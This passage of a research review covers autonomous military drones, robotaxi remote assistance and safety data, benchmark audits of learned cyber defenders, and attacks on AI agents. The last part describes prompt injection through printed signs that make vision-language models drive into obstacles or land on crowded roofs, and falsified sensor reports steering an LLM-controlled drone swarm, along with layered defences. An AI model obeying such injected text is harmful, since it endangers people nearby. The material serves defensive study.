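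An uncrewed jet has no seat for a safety pilot, so people supervise from the ground or from another aircraft. The US Air Force is testing several such jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which it intends to fly alongside crewed fighters. The manufacturer Anduril emphasised semi-autonomous piloting in the first flight test of its YFQ-44A, according to *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025). In semi-autonomous flight, software follows a mission plan and works the throttle and control surfaces, while a person gives commands, such as the order to return, instead of steering with a remote stick.

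The tests became more ambitious in 2026. In September, a second type of drone was flying with crewed fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). The Air Force also planned to test the drones with crewed aircraft in Emerald Flag, a large exercise (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). In October, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A made its first fully autonomous flight. Officials had recently announced a goal of 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

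The same month, an F-22 pilot controlled Anduril's drone from the cockpit for the first time, according to Trevithick's *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (2026). Singsit's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (2026) calls this "airborne tactical control", which suggests that the pilot chose the drone's tasks and its software flew it.

In November, several of these drones flew in formation for the first time under Hivemind, Shield AI's piloting software. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that they also carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Four of the drones have since joined their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

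These flights used real aircraft, so they are stronger evidence than a simulated dogfight that software can fly a combat jet. They are weaker evidence that it can do so under jamming, because orders from an F-22 arrive by radio and a test of cockpit control succeeds only if that link works. Fighting beyond visual range makes the problem harder, because the drone can't see its opponent with a camera and has to rely on radar or data from other aircraft, both of which an enemy can jam.

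### Drones that keep flying after jamming cuts the link

The best evidence from actual jamming comes from Ukraine. Small attack drones normally carry a camera and send live video to a pilot, who steers by radio. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) recounts that Jakub Jajcay, who served with a Ukrainian drone team from late 2024 to early 2025, found these drones highly susceptible to jamming.

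The pilot marks a target on the video while the link still works, and onboard software takes over for the last part of the flight. The software finds the target again in each new image and steers the drone towards it, so it doesn't need to know where the drone is on a map. According to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukrainian drones fly the last few hundred metres this way. At 25 metres a second, 300 metres takes 12 seconds, so the software only has to keep the drone on course briefly.

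The BBC adds that jamming is "impossible" at this stage, which is right for the control link because the drone no longer needs it. But a jammer can still defeat a drone that has only this kind of guidance by cutting the link before the pilot marks a target.

On a longer flight without satellites or a link, the drone also has to navigate. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, describes AI that helps drones and missiles find their way, recognise targets and correct their route under jamming, but can't yet fully replace the operator. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that AI guided some of the drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases after they lost their signal. The claim is a combatant's account of its own success, so it deserves some caution.

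#### How common the guidance is

Use of AI drones seems to have grown quickly. In the report cited by Business Insider, the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, judged that neither side was yet fielding them at scale. By July 2026, Trench Art was describing autonomous attack drones as "everywhere" and reporting that they were hitting Russian supply lines. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports that both armies use AI-powered drones and that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

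Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates Russia's first confirmed combat use of a Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. It also reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian drone that could choose its own targets.

Much of this AI still assists a human pilot. In June 2026, the Norwegian report *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) found that people still flew the drones by hand and that neural networks steered only the last stretch. It suggests that full autonomy may be technically possible but that armies probably don't want it.

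Some drones avoid jamming in a simpler way, by trailing a fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands without a radio signal. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20%. The cable limits range and can snag, but it keeps a person in control throughout the flight. For the National Guard at least, cable seems to have been a more important response to jamming than AI.

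#### How well it works

Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, puts the accuracy of drone strikes at 30–50% without AI and about 80% with it. If so, an army needs on average about 1.25 drones for each hit with AI, compared with two or three without it.

The size of the gain depends on what counts as an attempt. If half of all drones fail before the pilot can mark a target and 80% of the others hit, the success rate is 80% per marked target but 40% per launch. The pilots who get the new guidance first may also be more skilled. A fair comparison would send similar drones on similar missions with the guidance switched on and off, and count every launch.

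The other side also adapts. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian interview, discusses why jamming may be losing its effect and what decoy targets can achieve. Decoys make sense against this kind of guidance because software that follows an image doesn't need a radio signal but can follow the wrong target.

### What a robotaxi does aboard, and what people do

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars combine cameras with other sensors because cameras alone aren't enough, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company told the US Senate that its cars have redundant onboard computers, sensors and software, which make every real-time driving decision.

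A car can ask a remote worker for advice. If it stops at a blocked street, for example, the worker might suggest a way around. The car then checks whether the suggestion is safe and can reject it. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, which his office published, Waymo said that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anybody answers.

Waymo has too few remote workers to supervise every car constantly. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a US centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. At 50 km/h, a car covers about seven metres while a message travels abroad and back, not counting the time the worker needs to respond. This delay is acceptable for advice about a blocked street but much too long for avoiding a collision.

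Other companies give remote staff different amounts of control. Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort, starting from a standstill. Motional's can only approve or suggest a path. If the connection fails while one of them is helping, the car brings itself to a controlled stop. Nuro's cars also go to a safe state if they lose the connection completely.

In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office takes such stops as evidence that the cars depend on people. It also complains that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often staff intervene. Motional replies that it stops its cars out of caution and to keep track of its fleet.

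A car that can stop safely by itself doesn't need a remote driver, but it still depends on the link to be useful if it can't finish its journey without advice. The missing figures would show how much it depends on the link. They also matter for security, because a jammer could take such a car out of service without making it crash.

A self-driving car can reject bad advice from a remote worker, but its checks don't always catch it. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. One case doesn't show how often this happens. An intruder who got into the remote-assistance system could try to exploit the same weakness.

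### What Waymo's safety record shows

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction for crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95%. These results come from everyday service, unlike those for most agents in this field.

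Waymo tries to make its crash figures comparable with those for human drivers. It counts every crash in which anyone was reported hurt, regardless of fault, using reports that federal rules require. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city. It also raises the human injury figure, since an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be smaller, but still about 74%.

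The company did the analysis itself, but it used public crash data and a method from a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). In a separate study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

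Several limits remain:

- The comparison covers ordinary streets and leaves out freeways.
- Waymo hasn't driven far enough to give a separate result for deaths.
- The cities in the data have little snow, and the human figures aren't adjusted for time of day.
- The human average includes drunk and tired drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be a tougher standard.
- The benefit varies. Injury crashes fell by 90% in San Francisco but by 65% in Los Angeles, and by 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions but only 48% for rear-end collisions.

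The figures also apply only to Waymo. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

### Why ordinary traffic says little about attack

The record probably does contain some evidence about lost satellite signals, because tall buildings and tunnels block them every day. Deliberate attack is different. The crash rate that Waymo measures is roughly

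R = r + qc,

where r is the rate of ordinary crashes, q is the number of attacks per million miles, and c is the probability that an attack causes an injury crash. A passenger wondering what would happen during an attack needs to know c. If attacks are very rare, R reveals almost nothing about it.

If attackers had targeted one car every 100 million miles, the record would include about three attacks. If all three had caused injury crashes, they would account for three of the roughly 180 crashes. The headline figure would still have been 82% if the cars had defeated all three attacks, so we can't tell from the safety record whether the cars have an excellent defence or none.

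More driving doesn't solve this, because past traffic doesn't show how often people will attack. An ordinary hazard, such as a child running into the road, doesn't become more common because a car handles it badly, but an attacker who finds a weakness will use it again, choosing the place and weather where it works best.

Attacks can also hit many cars at once. Ordinary crashes mostly happen one at a time, so an average per mile describes them well. But if thousands of cars run the same software, one flaw could affect all of them at the same time, and an average based on years of separate crashes doesn't reflect that risk.

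To get evidence about c, testers have to attack the cars deliberately and count the outcomes. The DeLorean tests described earlier used this approach, but only by altering sensor readings in software. A comparable test of a robotaxi would send false satellite signals to a moving car on a closed track, including signals that drift slowly enough to pass the car's checks, and cut its link to remote staff at the same time.

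## How good are learned defenders, and what do their test scores show?

Researchers can test a cyber-defence agent without a real attacker, because the network, the attack and the defence can all run in software. A simulator can attack the same network hundreds of times and give each defender a score. Most of the evidence that learned defenders work comes from these scores. In the simulator, learned agents do far better than no defence, but the scores are a poor guide to small differences between defenders or to how the agents would cope with a different attacker.

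### How the simulated contest works

The fourth CAGE Challenge is now the contest researchers use most to compare teams of learned defenders. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes its simulated network, which has a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network where the attacker starts. Five defending ("blue") agents each guard part of the simulated network. Simulated users work on the same computers, and occasionally one falls for a phishing message that lets the attacker into another machine. The mission has three phases, and the agents must adjust which traffic they block as the rules change.

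A blue agent can examine a computer, set up a decoy, remove malicious programs, block traffic between zones or restore a computer to a clean copy. Examining a computer takes two time steps, removing a program takes three and restoring a computer takes five.

The attacker follows a script and doesn't learn from what the defenders do. Once it controls a computer, for example, it has fixed chances of searching for others and of disrupting services.

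The defenders lose points when users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts an important system. An episode lasts 500 steps, and the score is the average total over N episodes, usually 100:

score = (1/N) Σₑ Σₜ r(e, t),

where r(e, t) is the reward at step t of episode e. The rewards are penalties, so the best possible score is zero. Doing nothing scores about −6,593 and the contest's winner scored −114. A defender that scores −200 therefore avoids about 97% of the loss, at least against this attacker.

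### What the audit found

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits the CAGE 4 contest and the two defenders that researchers usually compare with their own. KEEP treats the network as a graph of connected computers and came fifth of 14 in the contest. H-MARL Expert appeared later and uses hand-written rules to choose among several learned skills. Both became standard comparisons because their developers released working copies, which none of the four teams that finished ahead of KEEP did.

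Both published scores hold up. Averaged over four runs, KEEP scored −191 (published: −194) and H-MARL Expert scored −131 (published: −130). The auditors then ran both on the same 100 simulated episodes and broke down the results:

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the same 100 episodes | −187 | −136 |
| Points lost to the charge for restoring computers | 77 | 37 |
| Score without that charge | −110 | −99 |
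| Score if agents don't check whether they are busy | −287 | −282 |

#### Orders to busy agents

If an agent receives an order before it has finished its last action, the simulator discards the order without reporting an error. The contest's maintainers intended this, but the standard observations don't show whether an agent is busy. The team still loses a point when the discarded order was to restore a computer.

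KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid this because their developers added code that checks whether each agent is busy. When the auditors switched the check off, KEEP lost another 100 points per episode and H-MARL Expert lost another 146. H-MARL Expert's score became twice as bad even though its agents carried out the same actions as before in all 100 episodes and so defended the network equally well. A new defender without the check could therefore score much worse than H-MARL Expert without defending the network any worse.

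The discarded orders can also distort tests of supervision. The auditors added a scripted supervisor that knew which computers were compromised and ordered the agents to restore them. Against an unusually destructive attacker, the supervisor recovered 49% of the extra loss for KEEP but only 14% for H-MARL Expert. H-MARL Expert's agents seemed much harder to direct because they were busy more often. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, it recovered 67% for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert.

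#### The missing charge

The one-point charge for each restore order doesn't appear in the contest's published reward tables, yet it makes up 41% of KEEP's loss and 27% of H-MARL Expert's. It also accounts for 40 of the 51 points between them. If each restore cost c points and neither defender changed its behaviour, the gap would be about

10.6 + 40.3c.

H-MARL Expert scores highest whatever the penalty for restoring a computer, but most of its lead under the contest's rules comes from restoring fewer computers. With no penalty, its lead would be smaller than the 15-point difference that Rice and colleagues once measured between two runs of the same copy of KEEP.

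Some penalty for restoring a computer is reasonable, because restoring takes the computer out of use. The right penalty depends on the network, and on a moving vehicle it could be far more than one point. A larger penalty would make KEEP look worse, especially since only 46% of its restores were on computers that the attacker held. That is still better than choosing at random, which would have been right about 19% of the time.

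#### Luck

KEEP's policy gives each action a probability and draws one at random, so KEEP can respond differently to the same situation. The contest's test program fixes the random numbers that control the network but not the ones that control these draws, so the same test gives a different score each time.

By repeating the test, the auditors separated the two sources of variation in KEEP's results. The policy's own draws had a standard deviation of 59.4 points, and differences between episodes had one of 21.0. The policy's share of the variance is therefore

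59.4² / (59.4² + 21.0²) ≈ 89%.

With the two sources combined, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If two defenders both vary this much, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap of less than about 17 points could easily be due to chance. The 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is well above that. The contest's top two entries were less than five points apart, so if they vary as much as KEEP does, their order is very weak evidence of which is better.

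Luck in training also affects scores. The auditors trained KEEP from scratch three times with a repaired version of its training program, and the resulting defenders scored −317, −219 and −190. One good defender is therefore weak evidence that the method that produced it is better than another. Rice and colleagues also checked five published tables of scores and found that none gave enough detail to make its numbers comparable. One table compared a team of seven agents with teams of five.

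Earlier contests had similar problems. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the simulator for the second challenge, some successful break-ins brought the defender no penalty and others never appeared in its observations. The organisers fixed two other bugs after the deadline. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks then had to retrain the winning agent before using it as a baseline in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023).

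### When the attacker changes

The first challenge had already shown that a learned defender can depend heavily on the attacker it trained against. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Highnam and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry. One of its defenders, trained against an attacker that knew the network's layout, scored −11 against that attacker but −61 against one that had to explore. To fix this, the team trained a second defender against the exploring attacker and added a controller to choose between the two. The combined system worked well against both attackers, but both had been used in its training.

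In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a new attacker against each of four leading defenders, using the results of simulated attacks as feedback.

| Defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score against the trained attacker | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −850 | 541% |
| Agents trained separately | −171 | −1,717 | 903% |
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −2,084 | 930% |
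| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −2,242 | 138% |

The average of the last column is 628%. A score that starts out positive can't fall by more than 100% without dropping below zero, but these scores are already negative, so the percentage measures how much the loss grew:

increase = (new loss − old loss) / old loss.

An increase of 628% means the new loss is about 7.3 times the old one. To find out whether the defenders did worse than no defence at all, researchers would also have to run the same attackers against an undefended network.

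The percentages also depend heavily on each defender's starting loss. H-MARL Expert lost an extra 717 points and the other version of H-MARL lost an extra 1,301, but the first looks far worse as a percentage because it started from a smaller loss. Adding up the losses of all four defenders, instead of averaging the percentages, still gives an increase of 376%.

The order of the four defenders didn't change, so tests against the standard attacker ranked them correctly in this case, but made all of them look much safer than they were.

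#### A simpler attacker does much of the same damage

Rice and colleagues wrote a harsher attacker by hand. It can take the same actions as the standard one but chooses them with different probabilities and returns more often to computers it already controls. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, so both lost about six times as much.

The trained attacker did almost exactly the same damage to H-MARL Expert, so an attacker didn't need to study this defender to beat it. Training the attacker seems to have mattered more against KEEP, whose loss was nearly twice as large in Trident, although the two tests used different copies of KEEP.

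Some of the extra loss probably comes from the attacker causing more damage with each computer it takes, rather than from the defenders making worse decisions. The hand-written attacker spends more time on actions that directly reduce the defender's score, so an undefended network would presumably lose more to it too. But KEEP lost less against seven of eight other scripted attackers than against the standard one.

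Masukawa and colleagues also trained an attacker with ordinary reinforcement learning, which raised the four defenders' losses by only 36% on average. Against one defender, it did less damage than the standard script. A developer who had tested only with this attacker would have concluded that the defenders were fairly robust. In a different simulator, CyberWheel, the ordinary learned attacker did more damage than the Trident attacker. Trident cut the defender's score from 4,575 to 36, a fall of 99%, and the ordinary attacker pushed it slightly below zero. It therefore seems sensible to test a defender against several kinds of attacker and report the worst result.

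The Trident attackers had a large advantage because they could practise against a defender that never changed. A real intruder rarely gets thousands of attempts on the same network, though one who obtained a copy of the defender could practise in private. Masukawa and colleagues suggest training attackers and defenders against each other in turn, which would show whether the weakness comes from learning itself or from training against a single scripted attacker.

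### Language models as defenders

Castro and colleagues used language models to control blue agents in the fourth challenge. At each step, the model read a description of what its agent could see, chose an action and gave a reason. The agents could also send each other one byte per step to report suspicious activity, how badly their own part of the network was compromised and whether they were busy.

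Teams run by the model GPT-4o-mini scored an average of −2,547 against a range of attackers, compared with −493 for teams that used KEEP's learning method. Against one attacker, the GPT-4o-mini teams did worse than no defence. A test took them 78 minutes instead of 45 seconds. At about one second per decision, they are fast enough to respond to many intrusions into an office network but far too slow to stop a false brake command. The models also made mistakes such as attributing a warning to the wrong agent.

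These results are weak evidence against today's language-model defenders. The researchers ran only two episodes per test and mostly used small, cheap models that are far less capable than current ones. The learned agents had trained on the contest's reward, but the researchers deliberately didn't tell the language models about it, to see how they would act on a realistic network.

The instructions also left out the option to wait. Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator would have discarded any order the model gave while its agent was busy. In the episode that Castro's team examined most closely, about a fifth of the model's decisions were orders to run an analysis while its agent was still setting up a decoy.

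The experiment shows that a language model can defend a network it never trained on, explain its choices and work alongside learned agents. In this episode it favoured decoys and analysis and avoided restoring computers. The learned agent mostly monitored, waited and removed malicious programs. It isn't clear which approach would be better on a real network, because the contest's reward penalises lost service but not stolen data.

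### From the simulator to real networks

Emulation is a middle stage between a simulator and a working network. An emulated network runs real operating systems and programs on virtual machines, so logins take time, commands sometimes fail and ordinary activity sets off alarms. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that an agent can learn quirks of its simulator, score very well there and then behave unpredictably elsewhere. It adds that without realistic users in the simulation, an agent may learn to stop attackers by disrupting normal traffic. Co-Decyber's agents similarly learned to shut parts down in advance.

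Early reports disagree about how closely CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE Challenges, matched the emulator it originally came with. Bates and colleagues wrote that CybORG's developers had confirmed that the two behaved consistently. But according to *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026), the original CybORG report gave a success rate of only 66% for agents that moved from one to the other.

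Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, reported that agents trained in a simulator transferred fully to an emulated network. However, their software had generated the simulator from that same network, so the result doesn't show that an agent can handle an unfamiliar one. The method is promising for a vehicle whose layout engineers know exactly.

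Researchers have also tested attacking agents. In *NASimEmu* (2023), an agent trained in simulation broke into an emulated network of ten machines, although unreliable connections made some of its actions fail. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved agents from one simulator to another without retraining them. An agent that won 99% of its attacks in the first simulator won 47% in the second. They then trained software to make the two simulators' observations look more alike. The gap narrowed, but only because the agent's success rate in the first simulator fell to 60%, while its rate in the second was 45%. In a third simulator that differed more from the first, the same technique raised the success rate from zero to 100%. Even a move between simulators can therefore succeed or fail depending on how engineers translate the observations.

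#### What happened on 37 virtual machines

Nyberg and colleagues ran the most informative test of defenders. Their agents trained in a simulator and then defended 37 virtual machines in 134 two-hour episodes. An agent could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network, but both actions counted against its score. The test used two attackers, one that headed straight for a payroll server and one that explored more widely. The table gives the average scores with simulated users at work, and the best possible score is again zero.

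| Defender | Attacker with one target | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | −9,525 | −12,157 |
| Learned agent | −13,205 | −14,270 |
| Learned agent trained with false alarms | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| People | −2,956 | −2,875 |

The first learned agent did worse than the hand-written rule against both attackers. The second beat the rule against both. It differed only in its training, where the simulator gave wrong information roughly 1% of the time. Real false alarms were more common, at about 3% per type of alert at each step, so training with a more realistic error rate might help further.

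Even the better agent did more harm than good against the attacker with one target. About 72% of its loss came from its own defensive actions, and doing nothing would have halved the loss. The agent was worth using against the exploring attacker, because that attacker took over many more machines.

The five people who tried the task did far better than any agent against the exploring attacker, mainly because they ignored false alarms. They had experience reading security logs and two hours to work, which the crew of a jammed vehicle would not have. The size of their lead is uncertain because only two or three people faced each attacker.

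#### Training without a simulator

Du and Kiekintveld avoid the problem of transfer by training their agent directly on an emulated network of eight machines. The agent learns to predict how the network will respond and then trains on those predictions, which reduces the practice it needs on the network itself. After three days of training, it lost about half as many points as two standard learning methods given the same computing resources.

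An episode on this network lasts about eight minutes, so one copy of the network can run roughly 500 episodes in three days. According to a comment in KEEP's training program, that defender stops improving at around 50,000 episodes. Learning from so little practice would be very useful, but the agent faced only two scripted attackers. The "operational networks" in the title are emulated, with no real users or intruders.

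### Claims that the tests refute, and questions they leave open

These results show that a defender that scores well against the standard attacker can still be vulnerable to others, and that an agent trained on clean simulated alerts can be unprepared for a network with false alarms. They don't rule out that learning can produce a good defender. Most of the defenders in these tests trained against a few scripted attackers, and researchers could still train them against attackers that adapt.

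Learned defenders are almost entirely untested in real use. Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning. Fixed playbooks already isolate or restore computers in working networks without human approval, so a learned agent would have to beat a good playbook. The emulated test compared its agents with only a very simple playbook, which acted on every alert.

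These tests all used networks of office-style computers, which are even less like the networks in vehicles. A vehicle bus might be easier to defend in some ways, since it has fewer devices and more regular traffic. But none of these scores includes a penalty that depends on whether the vehicle is moving.

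## How can an attacker deceive or take over the agent?

The simulated attackers in the previous section targeted the networks that the agents were defending. A real attacker can also target the agent itself by feeding it false information, tampering with its training or taking control of it. This may do more harm than attacking a vehicle with no agent, because the agent already has permission to steer the vehicle or shut down parts of it.

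An attacker can attack a drone through its radio links, sensors, firmware (its built-in software), ground control or maintenance, according to *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues, 2026). Nathaniel Bastian of DARPA complains in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that security work has been "overly focused on the model" and has neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

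| What the attacker reaches | What the attacker gains | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Influence over what the agent perceives, without breaking into anything | Comparison with other sensors |
| Alerts and logs | A hidden intrusion, or a harmful response to a false one | A second, independent source of evidence |
| Messages from other agents | Influence over many agents through one captured device | Signatures, plus checks against physical facts |
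| Training data and updates | A hidden flaw in every vehicle that receives the model | Control over the data, signed updates, gradual release |
| The agent's privileges | The power to delete, disable or isolate | Fewer privileges and reversible actions |

### Signs that a vision-language model obeys

An attacker can deceive a sensor from outside the vehicle, as in satellite spoofing. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, are also vulnerable because they can read text in images. If someone holds up a sign with an instruction on it, the model may treat it as an order. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it as an instruction.

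In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on three tasks. In the driving task, a car waits while people cross in front of it, and the sign is meant to make it move. In the landing task, a drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the sign is on the crowded one. In the tracking task, a police drone is looking for a particular patrol car, and lettering on a different car is meant to attract the drone.

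Simple signs often fail. In one driving scene, a one-word sign worked in one set of colours but not in another. The researchers therefore automated the search for effective signs. A language model proposed short phrases and learned from the target's answers, and a second program looked for the combination of phrase and colours that worked on the most images. The attacker must be able to query the same model and know its instructions, but doesn't need access to its inner workings.

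The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The middle column covers the images the researchers used to design the signs, and the last column covers images they had not used.

| Task and model | No sign | Sign | Sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL2.5 | 15.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
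| Driving, InternVL2.5 | 29.4% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking, InternVL2.5 | 14.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

InternVL2.5 made many of these mistakes even without a sign, as the "no sign" column shows. In the driving task, the sign raised its error rate by only about 25 percentage points, compared with about 76 for GPT-4o.

The signs also transferred better to new images with GPT-4o, which the researchers attribute to its better reading ability. If they are right, models that read better could be easier to command, unless they also learn which words to ignore. But two models are weak evidence for this, and both are well behind current ones.

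#### The test on a robot car

The researchers then printed the signs and put them in front of a small robot car. A second robot stood directly ahead, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the second robot and 92.5% with a sign beside it. InternVL2.5 did so in 17.4% of cases without a sign, 54.3% with one on the second robot and 42.1% with one beside it.

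Burbano and colleagues scored the models' answers to photographs from the car's camera. A paper sign still worked under real lighting and from different angles, but the test did not measure how often a moving car would hit something. For the landing task, they also simulated complete flights. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but flew to the dangerous one in 92% of runs when a sign was present.

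In the robot test, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and a possible collision in its explanation, but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move forward. A better camera wouldn't have helped, because the model perceived the scene correctly but gave the sign too much weight.

The landing result is also relevant to the recovery system that Ortiz Barbosa and Burbano proposed earlier, in which a language model picks an emergency landing place after an attack. An attacker who could force a drone to land might also be able to choose which roof it lands on. The planned program for verifying the landing place therefore looks essential.

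#### Why the obvious defences fall short

Burbano and colleagues argue that a vehicle in public places can't defend itself by ignoring all text in the camera image or by obeying only authenticated instructions, because it may have to follow a handheld sign from a road worker it has never encountered. They suggest filtering images for injected commands or training models to resist them, but they tested neither. They think the agent ultimately has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation.

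A simpler safeguard would be a separate distance sensor that brakes for any obstacle, regardless of the model's output. This would keep the robot car from hitting the car in front, but it wouldn't help the police drone, because following the wrong car doesn't break any safety limit.

### False reports to a drone swarm

Some agents rely on numbers instead of images. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) simulates three drones that collect data from 20 ground sensors. Every five seconds, a language model reads a report on each sensor's data backlog, remaining battery and radio link, then sends each drone to one sensor. A sensor that waits too long fills up and loses data.

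The attacker multiplies or divides some of the reported figures by three to make some sensors look urgent and others look as if they can wait. In missions without an attack, the swarm lost about 40 packets of data on average, counting failed transmissions. With the attack and no defence, it lost 125.

#### What each layer checks

The defence has five layers, each designed for an attacker who can get past the one before:

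- The integrity check requires a cryptographic code and a counter on each report, so an attacker on the link can neither forge a report nor resend an old one. It also rejects physically impossible values. It can't stop an attacker who controls the module that writes the reports, because that module signs false figures with its real key.
- The cross-check compares each report with what the system can work out independently. The positions of the drones and sensors predict the strength of each link, and the record of past visits predicts each battery level.
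- The backlog check uses arithmetic, because nothing else measures the backlog. Suppose a sensor holds 40 packets and the attacker reports 60. A drone collects 24 and four more arrive, which leaves 20, and the attacker reports 30. But 60 minus 24 is 36, so the reports imply that minus six packets arrived.
- The schedule check looks at the plan instead of the reports. If a sensor would go unvisited for more than 18 rounds, or two sensors would get too many of the visits, it sends a drone to the reachable sensor that has waited longest.
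- The fallback takes over when at least four of the last five rounds contained a rejection. It is a simple scheduler with no language model, and it works from past visits and the last accepted backlogs. This layer also keeps a log of every decision.

When nobody attacked, the full defence increased losses by only 2.7% and took about an eighth of a millisecond per decision.

#### Why old data did more harm than false data

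The next table shows what happened when the attacker altered reports on their way to the language model. A loss of 1 is the average for a mission with no attack and no defence. The last column shows how often all three drones went exactly where the attacker wanted.

| Active layers | Loss | Attacker's plan carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 6.6% |
| Integrity check | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Schedule check | 2.3 | 6.9% |
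| Integrity and schedule checks | 4.1 | 0% |
| Integrity check and fallback | 2.2 | 0.2% |

The integrity check caught every altered report and removed nearly all the attacker's control over the drones, but the swarm lost 79% more data than with no defence. When the attacker controlled the module that writes the reports, adding the cross-check also removed almost all of the attacker's control over the drones but increased data losses by 74%.

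The cause was the rule that replaced each rejected report with the last one the system had accepted. As long as the attacker kept tampering, the system rejected every new report and the figures never changed. The language model could keep receiving figures that showed a sensor as full long after a drone had emptied it, while data piled up at other sensors. The altered reports were probably more useful than the frozen ones because they still contained correct, current figures for the sensors the attacker had left alone.

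Checking the figures sent to the drones creates a new weakness. An attacker needs false figures that pass the checks to choose where the drones go, but can ruin the mission by sending figures that fail them, which is much easier.

The fallback repaired most of this damage, but the swarm spent 93% of its time under the simple scheduler and still lost more than twice as much data as normal. Homaei and colleagues never ran the fallback for a whole mission without an attack, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining loss the fallback itself caused. They also tested only one way to replace a rejected report. Filling the gap with predicted values, such as link strengths calculated from the drones' positions, might work much better.

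The schedule check detected no attacks, but it removed 37.5% of the extra loss when used alone. It uses visit records and positions, so false sensor reports can't affect its repairs.

Against attackers who knew about the checks and stayed within their limits, the full defence kept average losses within 8% of normal. This result is encouraging but unsurprising, because the checks limited these attackers to distortions of about 2%. The simulated mission also lasted only two and a half minutes and covered a square 100 metres wide. Link strengths vary more in a larger area, so the integrity check would have to accept a wider range of values.

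### Alerts that turn the defence into a weapon

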